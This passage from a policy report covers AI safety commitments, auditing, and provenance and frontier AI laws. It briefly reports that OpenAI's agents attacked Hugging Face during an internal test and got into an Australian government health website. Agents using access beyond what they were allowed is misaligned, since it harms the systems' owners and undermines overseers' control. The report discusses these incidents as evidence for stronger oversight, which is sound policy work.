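| Munich, 2024 | 20, then 27 | Work toward machine-readable marks on realistic AI content | End of 2024 | C2PA specification, given as an example |
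| Seoul, 2024 | 16, then 20 | Publish a framework with thresholds; hold back a model that cannot stay below them | February 2025 | FMF briefs on frameworks and thresholds |
| White House Accord, 2026 | 6 | Internal controls, internal team, external auditor, board committee | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | None agreed |

### How well companies scored

The fullest test of the 2023 promises is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has outsiders try to make its models misbehave. A company earned a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that the answer was yes. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

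The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on this commitment. The paper gives the average for it as 17% in one place and 23% in another, but only 17% matches the individual scores it reports.

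The six FMF members took the top six places, averaging 74% against 41% for the other ten companies. The FMF may deserve some of the credit, because its reports help members write the documents that earn points. The scoring is also partly circular, because seven companies earned a point for belonging to a forum that shares information about risks, largely through their FMF membership. But that was one question in 30, worth about three percentage points, so it explains little of the 33-point gap.

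A likelier explanation is that the FMF's members were already the companies doing most of this work. They have the largest safety teams, and the FMF admits only firms with a safety record. Inflection, which signed in July 2023 with the six but never joined the FMF, scored 37%. But it is only one comparison, and it lost most of its staff to Microsoft in March 2024.

The scores measure what companies publish, which may differ from what they do. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly, and a company has good reason not to describe its defences against theft in detail. The scores may also be too generous, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step. For example, Meta earned the point for protecting children through its work with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

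Provenance had the highest average score, 92%, partly because companies that make no sound or pictures passed automatically. The eight companies that do make them averaged 84%, and six of those eight sat on C2PA's steering committee. Yet the platforms in Indicator's audit correctly labelled only 30% of AI posts. Both results are possible because developers earn points for building a marking tool, regardless of what happens to the mark after someone uploads the file.

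The study also has no score from before July 2023, so it cannot show whether the promises changed anything. For instance, all 16 companies reported what their models could do, but they would have advertised that anyway. The researchers recommended that future commitments be precise, fit each company's role and include a way for the public to check them. The 2026 Accord is better in some ways, since its signatories have dates and promise an external auditor. But Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, signed the same text as the model developers, and the signatories have not promised to publish the audit reports, which go to the board.

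Checks on the Seoul commitments mostly test whether a framework exists. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted 12 companies with published policies in March 2025, a month after the deadline, compared with 20 signatories. One of the 12, xAI, had published only a draft. It promised a revision within three months, missed that date and published the final version in August. Such a count is reliable, but it doesn't distinguish vague frameworks from strict ones.

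For the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, a panel of outside experts instead reviews evidence on each company and awards letter grades for quality. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five companies around a D. Grades can reflect how good a plan is, which yes-or-no questions miss, but they also depend on who sits on the panel. The reviewers measure companies against their own idea of adequate safety, so a company can keep every promise it made and still get a D. For example, the request in the Summer 2026 edition that OpenAI adopt thresholds outsiders could enforce was a criticism of the promise itself.

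### Chemical plants and nuclear reactors

Other dangerous industries tried self-regulation long before AI developers did, and researchers have had time to measure the results. After a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the main association of American chemical manufacturers introduced Responsible Care, a set of codes on pollution, plant safety and emergencies. Companies had to endorse the codes to remain members. They mostly assessed their own progress, and the association did not publicly punish members that lagged.

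In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic release reports that US federal law requires from factories. They found no evidence that the programme had sped up its members' improvement. Members were reducing their pollution more slowly, relative to their industry, than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that such programmes are vulnerable to companies that want the reputation without the cost, unless the programme can impose explicit penalties.

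Companies chose whether to join, so members may have differed from non-members in ways the study could not account for. A later study by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger, *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), tried to correct for this and found worse results. Plants owned by members released about 16% more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants.

American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the accident at Three Mile Island, and every company that runs a commercial US reactor belongs to it. Teams that include experienced staff from other operators inspect each plant about every two years. INPO then rates the plant, and the operator's chief executive hears the rating in front of other chief executives. A poor rating can also raise the plant's insurance premiums.

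In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees describes how this worked at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) shut the plant in 1987 after finding operators asleep on duty. INPO then criticised management so severely that the company's chairman and president left early the next year.

Unplanned reactor shutdowns fell sharply over the following decades. INPO can't be credited with the whole decline, because the NRC was also tightening its supervision and there were no reactors outside INPO for comparison. INPO also keeps its plant reports confidential, so the public has to trust its judgement. Still, the contrast with Responsible Care is important, because INPO sent inspectors, its ratings had consequences, and a company that ignored it faced a regulator able to close the plant.

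Nuclear operators also had less to lose by being open with one another, because most were regional monopolies and could share their mistakes without losing customers. Each also knew that an accident at one plant could turn the public against them all. AI developers face a similar shared risk, but they compete for the same customers and staff. They would probably need a stronger outside authority than INPO had, and under the Accord they have a weaker one.

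### What an outside assessor can see

The two main kinds of outside check are audits, which compare what a company did with what it promised, and evaluations, which test the model itself. A company could pass an honest audit with a dangerous model if its framework required little. It could also pass by rewriting the framework. For example, an auditor would have had to check the pause pledge under Anthropic's January 2026 policy but not under the March version.

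Under a voluntary system, developers can withdraw the access that evaluators need. Anthropic chose not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to the UK government's AI Security Institute for testing before release, a first for a major model, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). Governments can also withhold information. Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reported that in August 2026 the White House declined to publish a model evaluation framework it had reviewed with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others. As a result, outsiders could not judge whether the framework's tests were any good.

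Amodei's proposal for embedded evaluators would give outsiders permanent access. Anthropic committed to the proposal in September, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators can watch training runs and internal tests, while those who arrive shortly before a launch see only the finished model. A check before release would have missed the attack that OpenAI's agents made on Hugging Face during an internal test. But evaluators who spend years among a company's staff may come to share the staff's view of what is normal.

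Fladgate reported that OpenAI and Anthropic have also been negotiating a legally binding agreement to test each other's models. Each would look for weaknesses through the other's ordinary commercial interface, and both would guarantee not to keep the other's data. Few other testers would be as skilled or as eager to find faults. But the agreement would cover only models already on sale, so neither company would see what the other was training.

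### Audit laws, and who chooses the auditor

Several states have begun to require checks by law. Jonathan Tam of the law firm Baker McKenzie describes the duties in four of them. Large developers in California have had to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026. New York's law takes effect in January 2027. Connecticut's focuses on internal risk reporting and whistleblower protection. Illinois's SB 315 goes furthest on outside checking by requiring annual independent audits of compliance from 2028. Members of Congress from both parties have proposed federal audits, but none of their bills has become law.

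As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models, and given developers of certified models some protection in lawsuits over injuries. Developers would have chosen their certifier from those approved. The attorney general's approval would have kept out the worst certifiers, but the others would still have had a reason to attract customers by being lenient. AB 1405, also introduced in 2025, would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and let the public report misconduct. Governor Gavin Newsom's executive order of 18 September 2026 gave an expert group two months to propose ways to strengthen California's AI safety laws, and sought to speed up independent oversight.

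Under the White House Accord, each company hires its own auditor. The best evidence on that arrangement comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, describes an experiment in which some factories kept this system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had a second team repeat some of the measurements. Auditors chosen by the factories often reported pollution just under the legal limit when it was above it. The randomly assigned auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a factory as compliant, and the factories they audited then cut their pollution.

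Part of that remedy would be easy to copy. Developers could pay into a common fund, and SAFA or a government office could assign the auditors. The repeat measurements would be harder, because a second team can measure the same chimney, but two careful teams testing the same AI model may get different answers. Common test methods, which the FMF's cyber report lists as future work, would therefore help honest auditing as much as they would help compare models.

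A smaller step would be to take the choice of auditor away from managers. Since 2002, American law has required the audit committee of a listed company's board, made up of independent directors, to appoint the company's financial auditor and set its pay, and has prohibited the auditor from selling the company many kinds of consulting. The Accord's signatories have already promised an independent board committee that receives the auditor's reports, and they could also let it hire and dismiss the auditor. But the companies are to hire their auditors by the end of December, and some of those committees may not meet until a month later.

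## Carrying a private standard into law and formal standards

A company can withdraw a voluntary commitment, as Anthropic did with its pause pledge, but it can't opt out of a law. Legislators seldom know enough to write technical rules for AI, so several recent laws rely partly on standards that industry writes. A private standard can gain official force in four main ways, listed from weakest to strongest.

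| Route | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Room for industry practice | The law sets a goal, and companies can cite a common standard as evidence that they met it | California's SB 53 on frontier AI |
| Official code | A government-backed code tells companies which standard to use, but they choose whether to sign | The EU code for general-purpose AI models, which names the robots.txt protocol |
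| Formal adoption | ISO or a similar body publishes the text as its own standard | The web accessibility guidelines, now ISO/IEC 40500 |
| Binding reference | The law orders companies to follow the text | Nevada's law on payment card security |

A Nevada law passed in 2009 requires any business in the state that accepts payment cards to comply with the current version of the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard. Visa, Mastercard, American Express, Discover and JCB founded the council that writes the standard. When the council revises it, these businesses' legal duties change without a vote by the legislature. None of the AI laws described below gives C2PA's specification or the Frontier Model Forum's reports as much legal force.

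Companies are free to ignore ISO standards, but adoption by ISO still matters, partly because of trade law. Under a World Trade Organization agreement, governments that write technical rules for goods must generally base them on the relevant international standards. A government can now write its own rule for camera signatures without mentioning C2PA. If C2PA's text were an ISO standard, a trading partner could ask the government to justify departing from it. The agreement covers cameras but not online services, so ISO adoption would have less influence on rules for social media.

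### How the C2PA specification went to ISO

In August 2024, Parsons and Rosenthol told a World Wide Web Consortium group that C2PA had sent version 2.1 of its specification to ISO for "Fast Track standardization" (*Content Credentials & the C2PA*, 2024). The draft went to ISO/TC 171/SC 2, the subcommittee for document file formats and the authenticity of information. According to ISO, the subcommittee has 22 participating countries and a working group on content provenance. ANSI holds the secretariat, and the PDF Association, an industry group, runs it.

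Adobe, which employed both speakers, probably had some influence on the choice of subcommittee. Adobe invented the PDF format and gave it to the same subcommittee, which published it as ISO 32000 in 2008.

An ISO standard normally starts as a proposal and goes through a working draft and a committee draft before the main ballot, where countries vote on a "draft international standard". The fast track skips the early stages and takes an existing standard, from any source, straight to the main ballot. Any country that participates in a committee can propose a standard this way. So can an organisation with a Category A liaison, which lets it receive the committee's documents and contribute to its work but not vote. C2PA has a Category A liaison with the subcommittee.

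ISO and IEC run a similar procedure in their joint committee on information technology, which accepts finished specifications from approved submitters. The World Wide Web Consortium used this procedure for its accessibility guidelines in 2012. C2PA's host, the Joint Development Foundation, is also an approved submitter and used it for SPDX, a format for listing the components of a program. C2PA could therefore have asked its host to submit the specification there, but the specification went to the PDF subcommittee instead.

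The fast track saves years of drafting, but it limits what newcomers can change. When national experts first see the design, it is already complete, and companies may have built it into products. The experts can object to a clause, but they are unlikely to persuade anyone to choose a different design. Someone who thinks C2PA chose the wrong kind of certificate, for instance, would have to justify changing every camera and program that already uses it.

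### Where ISO 22144 stands

The ISO version is ISO 22144, *Authenticity of information — Content Credentials*. The project began on 28 October 2024, according to *Authenticity of Information*, the project page of DIN, Germany's national standards body. In January 2025 the page listed the document as ISO/DIS 22144, a draft ready for the main ballot.

The Association for Information Science and Technology (ASIS&T), a professional society, was among the groups that considered the draft. According to its *ISO/DIS 22144, Authenticity of Information*, a positive vote would have sent the document straight to publication. ASIS&T dates its "No" vote to 19 March 2025. It did not object to the technical details but wanted the committee to update the list of other standards that the text relies on. The society's vote doesn't show how the countries voted.

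By July 2025, however, DIN had renumbered the project ISO/CD 22144, marking it as a committee draft, and still listed it that way a year later. The project had moved back from the main ballot to the stage the fast track was supposed to skip. The likeliest explanation is that the draft failed its ballot or drew objections the committee couldn't settle by light editing, but the listings don't give a reason.

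An undated copy of ISO's catalogue page for *Authenticity of Information — Content Credentials* still shows the draft in the main ballot. The copy is probably older than DIN's dated pages, which show the change and the later stage. On this evidence, ISO 22144 was an unpublished committee draft in the summer of 2026, so a company's claim to comply with "the ISO standard for Content Credentials" is premature.

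Two votes normally remain after a committee draft. The main ballot lasts twelve weeks, and the confirmation vote on the final text lasts eight weeks (ISO, 2026). If the main ballot opened in January 2027, the two votes alone would take until June, not counting time to deal with comments.

ISO was already drafting an extension to ISO 22144 before it had finished that standard. The Serbian standards institute's page *Authenticity of information* lists the extension, ISO/CD 32008, which adapts Content Credentials to PDF files and relies on ISO 22144 for the basic format. Comments on the ISO/CD 32008 draft closed in August 2025.

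### Who controls the next version

C2PA still develops its specification through its own Technical Working Group and has published versions 2.2, 2.3 and 2.4 since submitting a copy to ISO. ISO's rules make the subcommittee responsible for maintaining any edition that ISO publishes. C2PA can comment as a liaison, and its members' staff can join national delegations, but countries cast the votes.

Adobe handed over PDF more completely. After 2008, ISO's experts wrote the next major version, PDF 2.0, and published it in 2017. The format had a single official text, but users waited nine years for the new version. C2PA's arrangement lets it fix a security flaw within months, but its text and ISO's may then differ. ISO could reduce that risk by adopting each major C2PA version, as it did with version 2.2 of the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines in 2025, thirteen years after it adopted version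 2.0.

### JPEG Trust is a different standard

People sometimes confuse ISO 22144 with JPEG Trust (ISO/IEC 21617), which comes from the committee responsible for the JPEG image format. ISO published the first part of JPEG Trust, *Information technology — JPEG Trust* (2025), as an international standard in January 2025.

C2PA stores its manifests in a container that the JPEG committee designed, and JPEG Trust takes many of its definitions from C2PA. A draft second edition of JPEG Trust, which ISO prepared in August 2025, includes version 2.1 of the C2PA specification in its requirements. Some of C2PA's text has therefore reached a formal standard indirectly, ahead of ISO 22144.

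JPEG Trust adds a way to judge a file for a particular purpose. A group of users writes a "trust profile", which is a set of conditions, and a program checks the file's history against them and reports how well the file meets them. A newspaper's profile might require a camera signature and reject any AI editing, while an advertising agency's might accept AI editing but require a statement of who owns the rights. C2PA leaves such judgements to people. The JPEG committee has also brought a separate part on watermarking to the committee draft stage, in response to calls from governments (JPEG, 2026).

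### Marking AI content under EU law

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers of AI generators to mark their output in a machine-readable form. Amendments that took effect in July gave providers of generators already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply. Separately, anyone who publishes a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial.

The Act does not name C2PA. It requires marks that are "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable" as far as this is technically feasible. Companies may take account of cost and the state of the art, "as may be reflected in relevant technical standards". C2PA has a strong claim to be interoperable because any company can build a checker, but its claim to be robust is weak because an ordinary website can accidentally remove a manifest.

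The Commission's code of practice on marking AI content deals with this weakness by combining methods. Its first draft, from December 2025, called for digitally signed metadata and an invisible watermark. IPTC (2026) wrote in July that the code recommends using watermarks and C2PA together. C2PA's format is an obvious choice for the signed metadata, but a company could use another one. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with Article 50.

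A related specification may get a more direct endorsement. When C2PA dropped its assertion about AI training, the Creator Assertions Working Group wrote a replacement that lets publishers refuse permission for AI training on their work. According to IPTC, the European Commission has been assessing the replacement for a list of agreed opt-out methods, which it expected to finish in late 2026. If the assertion is included, publishers will have official support for the claim that AI companies should read it.

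### California's rule for platforms

California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024 as SB 942, applies to generators with more than a million monthly users. AB 853, passed in 2025, delayed its start from January to 2 August 2026 and extended it to platforms and camera makers. A provider must embed a hidden disclosure in the images, video and sound its system makes, giving the provider's name, the system and version, the time and a unique identifier. It must also offer a free detection tool. The law allows civil penalties of $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation.

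The hidden disclosure must be "consistent with widely accepted industry standards", but the Act does not name C2PA or any other standard. A C2PA manifest can hold all the required information. The Act uses "manifest disclosure" to mean a visible label, not a C2PA manifest.

The rules for platforms start on 1 January 2027 and cover social networks, file-sharing services, large messaging services and search engines with more than two million monthly users. Each platform must look for provenance data in the content it distributes, tell users when the data reliably shows that AI made the content or a camera captured it, and let them inspect the data. Where technically feasible, a platform must not knowingly remove the data. Makers of cameras and phones must offer hidden disclosures in devices first produced for sale in the state from 2028 onward.

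These duties apply at the point where most labels on AI images now disappear. LinkedIn, for example, shows a Content Credentials symbol on some pictures but strips the C2PA data from the copy it displays, according to IPTC. Users who download that copy can't check it themselves. If LinkedIn keeps doing this after 1 January, it will have to argue that preserving the data is not technically feasible, which would be difficult because its owner, Microsoft, helped found C2PA.

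California's platform rules protect only data that follows "widely adopted specifications adopted by an established standards-setting body". C2PA calls itself a standards organisation and has hundreds of members, so a court would probably accept it as such a body. But a platform that wanted to avoid the rules could object that neither ANSI nor ISO has approved C2PA's process. It could not seriously raise that objection to an ISO standard, so ISO 22144, which is unfinished, would be useful in California as soon as it is published.

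### China's state-written alternative

Chinese regulators wrote the format into their own standard. Four government agencies issued rules on labelling AI-generated content in March 2025, and a mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025, sets out the details. Both took effect on 1 September 2025.

The Chinese standard specifies details that American and European law leave to industry. The visible label on a picture must be at least 5% as tall as the picture's shorter side. The file's metadata must contain a field called AIGC, which records whether the content is AI-generated, who produced it and its identifying number. Platforms must check this field and label the file as AI-generated if the field identifies it as such. If the field is missing but the uploader says that AI made the file, they label it as possibly AI-generated. If they find only other traces of AI, they label it as suspected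 AI-generated content.

Engineers can build a generator's labels directly from the Chinese standard, whereas under EU rules they have to decide what counts as "robust". C2PA requires a digital signature, but the Chinese standard only reserves space where a company may add its own protection, so anyone with a metadata editor can change an unprotected label. The Chinese standard also covers only AI output, so a photographer can't use it to show that a picture came from her camera. A company that sells the same generator in Shanghai and San Francisco may have to write two sets of metadata into each picture.

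### Frontier AI laws and industry practice

Legislators have not adopted the Frontier Model Forum's definition of a frontier model, which compares a model's performance with that of older models. Instead, they count the arithmetic operations used in training, a measure the Forum considers a poor guide to danger. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) sets out the thresholds in the first three rows of the table and notes that the research group Epoch AI had counted 33 models at or above the European threshold by June 2025. Far fewer exceed the American threshold, which is ten times higher.

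| Rule | Start | Main threshold | Deadline for reporting a serious incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | More than 10^26 operations; the strictest duties also require revenue above $500 million | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent |
| EU AI Act, with its code for general-purpose models | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | More than 10^25 operations | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
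| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Same as California | 72 hours |
| Australia's plan | Undecided | Undecided | "Rapidly" |

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a frontier AI framework. The framework must describe how the developer approaches incorporating "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The law doesn't specify which documents qualify. The Frontier Model Forum's reports are strong candidates for the last category, since all six members had a chance to shape them and few other groups write about the same risks.

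California does not require anyone to follow those reports. But if a developer commits in its framework to running the tests the Forum recommends for biological weapons and then skips them, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. The Forum's advice becomes enforceable because the developer adopted it. Since the law punishes breaking a commitment more readily than making a weak one, a cautious lawyer might advise the company to describe its practices vaguely.

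New York amended its RAISE Act in March 2026 to copy much of California's approach, so one framework will probably satisfy both states. New York's deadline for reporting serious incidents is earlier, though, so a company must meet that deadline when an incident falls under both laws. The two states would have a practical reason to accept a common incident form, which a consortium could draft.

In the EU, independent experts wrote the code of practice for general-purpose AI models, with comments from about a thousand participants. The Commission published it in July 2025. It requires developers of the most powerful models to assess the risks of harmful manipulation and loss of human control as well as weapons and cyberattacks, a wider list than the one the Frontier Model Forum concentrates on. Five of the Forum's six members signed. Meta refused, so it must show the regulator in some other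 way that it complies with the AI Act.

The code's copyright chapter requires signatories to obey robots.txt, a private standard that lets website owners tell automated programs which pages to leave alone. The Internet Engineering Task Force, an open group that writes internet standards, published the specification. The safety chapter names no equivalent standard, largely because nobody has written a test for dangerous abilities as exact as a robots.txt file.

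Australia's government announced on 10 November 2026 that it would legislate for frontier AI and propose a new regulator with "significant penalties" to enforce the rules. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists six proposed duties:

- maintain security controls during development and use
- identify and manage serious risks
- allow independent evaluation of models
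- report incidents quickly to the government
- publish a safety and security framework
- respond to updated standards and rules as the technology changes

On the same day, the government published recommendations from its review of an incident in which OpenAI's agents got into an Australian government health website. Among other measures, the review called for considering mandatory, time-limited reporting of AI misbehavior. Voluntary exchanges between developers had not given the government what it considered adequate disclosure.

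The government had not published a draft bill or decided which companies the law would cover. The last duty doesn't specify who would write the updated standards. The regulator could write them with technical advice from the Australian AI Safety Institute, or it could accept documents from ISO or an industry body. If it accepts outside documents, following a report written for six American companies could become a condition of doing business in Australia. The law firm notes that the plan doesn't mention limits on using companies' incident reports against them, which could make companies slower to report.

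### Why EU law reserves harmonised standards for European bodies

A harmonised standard is one that the European Commission has requested to support an EU law. Once the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's *Official Journal*, regulators must presume that a company following the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. A regulator who disagrees has to prove that the company does not comply. A company can comply in another way, but it then has to show that it meets the requirements, so most companies follow the standard.

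Because harmonised standards have significant legal effects, a 2012 EU regulation allows only three organisations to write them: CEN, CENELEC (for electrical equipment) and ETSI (for telecommunications). These organisations must help small companies, consumers, workers and environmental groups take part, and the Commission and national governments can object to the result. In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that harmonised standards form part of EU law, which made it harder to justify leaving them to a private consortium.

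ETSI traditionally gave companies direct votes, including companies based outside Europe. In 2022 the EU responded to worries about their influence by requiring national standards bodies to make the main decisions on Commission requests for standards, including whether to accept a request and whether to adopt the resulting standard. A consortium whose steering committee is mostly large American companies would face the same objection.

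C2PA could still gain formal recognition in the EU in two ways. CEN can adopt ISO standards as European ones, so ISO 22144 could eventually become a European standard. The Commission can also approve specifications from consortia for use in public purchasing if they come from an open process and meet conditions on patents. A city could then require Content Credentials when it buys cameras for its press office.

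Neither route would give C2PA a legal presumption of compliance with Article 50. The AI Act provides such a presumption for high-risk AI systems and general-purpose models, but not for the duty to mark AI content. A European version of ISO 22144 would be good evidence of the state of the art, but a regulator could still find that the standard wasn't robust enough.

### What governments gain from private standards

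Speed is the easiest advantage to demonstrate. CEN and CENELEC missed their original 2025 deadline for standards on high-risk AI. Partly for that reason, the July 2026 amendments postponed the high-risk duties due in August 2026 to December 2027, and a further group to August 2028. By contrast, the experts finished the code for general-purpose models in about ten months. C2PA published three new versions of its specification while its ISO draft went back a stage.

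Governments also get expertise that formal committees may lack. The information scientists who voted against the ISO draft called it "very technical" and commented only on the bibliography. Their comments were useful but didn't test the cryptography. The strongest published criticism of C2PA's security came from researchers who tried to fool the approved products, and C2PA could act on some of their suggestions without waiting for 22 countries to vote.

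### Private rules with public force

Under California's platform rule, private decisions can alter legal duties. Platforms need to preserve data only if it follows a widely adopted specification, and the most likely one is C2PA's. Google, Meta and Microsoft have seats on C2PA's steering committee and own platforms that the law covers. If the committee made some part of a manifest optional, their platforms might have less data to show and preserve. There's no sign that they plan to do this, but companies should not be able to reduce their own legal duties by a committee vote. California could prevent this by listing the information that platforms must preserve, as it already does for the hidden disclosure.

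Nevada's payment card law has the same weakness of automatically adopting future revisions of a private standard. When a US federal agency refers to a private standard in a regulation, it must specify the edition, and later revisions don't apply until the agency approves them. Some state courts go further and treat automatic adoption as an unlawful transfer of legislative power.

### Old versions and paywalls

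Citing a fixed edition of a standard prevents a private body from changing the law by revising the standard, but it can leave the law out of date. Federal accessibility rules for government technology still refer to version 2.0 of the web guidelines, from 2008, although the World Wide Web Consortium has since published 2.1 and 2.2. The JPEG Trust draft of August 2025 required C2PA 2.1, three months after Rosenthol announced 2.2. C2PA (2026) was promoting 2.3 by February 2026, and version 2.4 followed in April.

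An outdated version of a provenance standard can be insecure as well as inconvenient. Version 2.1 of the C2PA standard fixed publicly known security flaws. If a legislature had written version 2.0 into law early in 2024, a camera maker might have had to choose between obeying the law and fixing those flaws.

The EU code's reference to robots.txt is a sensible compromise. It names the current specification and accepts a later version only if the Internet Engineering Task Force shows that AI companies and website owners can implement it. For C2PA, a regulator could approve each new version after a short public comment period and let companies apply security fixes immediately.

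Formal adoption can also put a free text behind a paywall. C2PA's specification is free, but DIN Media's *Authenticity of Information* (2025) offers the 165-page ISO draft from €154.60, and ISO's catalogue lists it at 132 Swiss francs. That expense is negligible for a large camera maker but may matter to a volunteer who maintains a free checking tool, especially if she also needs the other standards that the text cites. She can read C2PA's version instead, but it won't include any changes ISO's committee makes to the requirements.

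In March 2024, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the Commission had to give two non-profit groups access to four harmonised standards, three of them on toy safety, because people need to be able to read the rules that apply to them. The ruling doesn't make ISO standards free in general. Sponsorship is a simpler remedy. Since 2023, several software companies have paid for the PDF Association to give away copies of the current ISO standard for PDF. C2PA's largest members could easily do the same for ISO 22144, and California would have good reason to ask them to before using that standard to define what platforms must preserve.

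## Judging legitimacy and accountability

California's platform law and its frontier AI law both give weight to documents that companies write together, and voters cannot remove the people who write them. Whether the public should accept this depends on how the companies wrote the documents and how much the documents benefit everyone else. Researchers have studied the same problem in accounting, forestry and electrical goods, and trade negotiators have written a checklist for it.

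### What research on private rule-makers found

For *The New Global Rulers* (2011), the political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli surveyed American and European companies about their dealings with ISO, IEC and the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB), a private body whose accounting rules many countries require. Expertise and money helped companies get the rules they wanted but weren't enough on their own. The companies that won tended to hear about proposals early and to come from countries whose standards organisations could present a single position. European companies therefore had an advantage at ISO over American ones, whose many competing standards organisations made a single position harder to reach.

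Early information matters at least as much in a consortium. A human rights group that first sees a C2PA draft when public comment opens is in much the same position as the ISO experts who received a finished design. Asking when outsiders first saw a proposal is therefore more useful than asking whether they could comment on it.

Legal scholar Julia Black argued in a 2008 article on private and international regulators that an organisation is legitimate when people accept its right to govern them. Different groups accept it for different reasons, such as its legal basis, fairness, democratic credentials or results, so satisfying one group may offend another. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) keeps dangerous test results private, which may lead security specialists to trust it more and open-government campaigners to trust it less. A weakness of judging by acceptance is that people also accept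 rules because they do not know who wrote them.

Graeme Auld and three co-authors applied this kind of research to AI in *Governing AI through Ethical Standards* (2022). They described three paths, in which companies write standards to fend off government rules, to push governments towards particular rules, or to change how people think about a problem. They judged that AI standards were then mostly on the second path, and that whichever standards came first could keep a lasting advantage. The companies planning the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) first sought a federal body and then went ahead without one. Motives are therefore a poor basis for judging it, since the same people can pursue more than one path and outsiders can't know what they intend.

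### The WTO's six principles

The World Trade Organization (WTO) faced a narrower version of the problem. Because its trade rules give international standards special weight, its members had to agree on what makes a standard international. In 2000, the WTO committee on technical barriers to trade adopted six principles for developing such standards. McDaniels, Molina and Wijkström (2018), in *How Does the Regular Work of WTO Influence Regional Trade Agreements?*, call this arguably the committee's most important decision in more than twenty years. They examined 260 regional trade agreements to see how far negotiators had taken up the principles, which the WTO (2017) reprints in its collection of committee decisions:

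- Transparency: interested parties in all WTO countries can easily see the work programme, the proposals and the final text, and have time to comment in writing.
- Openness: relevant organisations from any WTO country can take part at every stage, on equal terms.
- Impartiality and consensus: the process does not favour a particular supplier, country or region, and the organisation tries to reconcile conflicting views.
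- Relevance and effectiveness: the standard meets real needs and, where possible, states the performance required instead of dictating a design.
- Coherence: the organisation avoids duplicating other organisations' standards.
- Development: the organisation takes account of the obstacles that developing countries face in taking part, and helps them.

Compared with the five attributes that US agencies look for, the WTO's list adds coherence and development but omits appeals. Anyone judging a consortium should use criteria from both lists.

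Weiss (2016) interprets the decision to mean that a standard is international because of the process that produced it, whatever the name of the organisation that wrote it. He was writing for ASTM, an American standards organisation that benefits from this interpretation because its standards are used abroad. The European Union has generally given more weight to ISO, IEC and the International Telecommunication Union. If Weiss is right, C2PA could in principle claim international status without waiting for ISO, but the FMF could not, because it admits only frontier developers.

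### Three questions, and a definition of accountability

The WTO's principles mostly protect suppliers and countries from unfair treatment. They would not stop a fair committee from writing a weak safety rule. A fuller test asks three separate questions:

- Were affected people heard? Find out who bears the consequences of the rule, when they first saw a draft and what changed because of them.
- Was the procedure fair and visible? Look for published minutes, written replies to objections, a record of votes, and an appeal to someone who did not make the decision.
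- Does the result protect the public? Look for tests by people whom the members neither chose nor paid, and for evidence that harm fell.

A consortium can give objectors a hearing, an appeal and a published vote count without adopting the protection they want, as the World Wide Web Consortium did in 2017. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, had joined to oppose a specification for playing copy-protected video in web browsers. It feared that companies would use copyright law against researchers who found security flaws in the copy protection, and it asked members to promise not to. The consortium approved the specification without that promise. The EFF appealed, and the members voted 108 to 57 for publication, with 20 abstentions. The EFF then resigned.

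Accountability is easier to define than legitimacy. In an influential 2007 definition, the scholar Mark Bovens described it as a relationship in which one party must explain its conduct to another, which can ask questions, pass judgement and perhaps impose consequences. Checking whether a consortium is accountable means identifying who can demand an explanation, who must give it, and what happens if the explanation is poor. A consortium that publishes all its documents is transparent, but it isn't accountable to readers unless someone has to answer their questions.

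### Applying the test

| What to check | FMF | C2PA | SAFA, as planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes of decisions | None among its listed publications | None known to be public, though it publishes a history of changes | Nothing public |
| Public comment | Formal period for the jailbreak scale; an email address for the cyber report | Public review of drafts | Nothing public |
| Outside votes | None on the board | Non-company members join working groups; the steering committee has the final say | Undecided |
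| Appeals | None known to be public | Dispute resolution for companies seeking certification; none described for the specification | Undecided |
| Funding | Members' fees, with yearly totals published | Members; no separate accounts known to be public | The companies; amounts not public |

The FMF has listened to outside experts on biology and invited comments on its jailbreak scale, but the advisory board that its founders promised has no visible role. The FMF could improve its procedure this winter by publishing the comments and its reasons for rejecting any. There is little evidence on the third question. The 2025 study of the White House promises found that FMF members published more about their safety work than other companies did, but publishing more does not show that they caused less harm.

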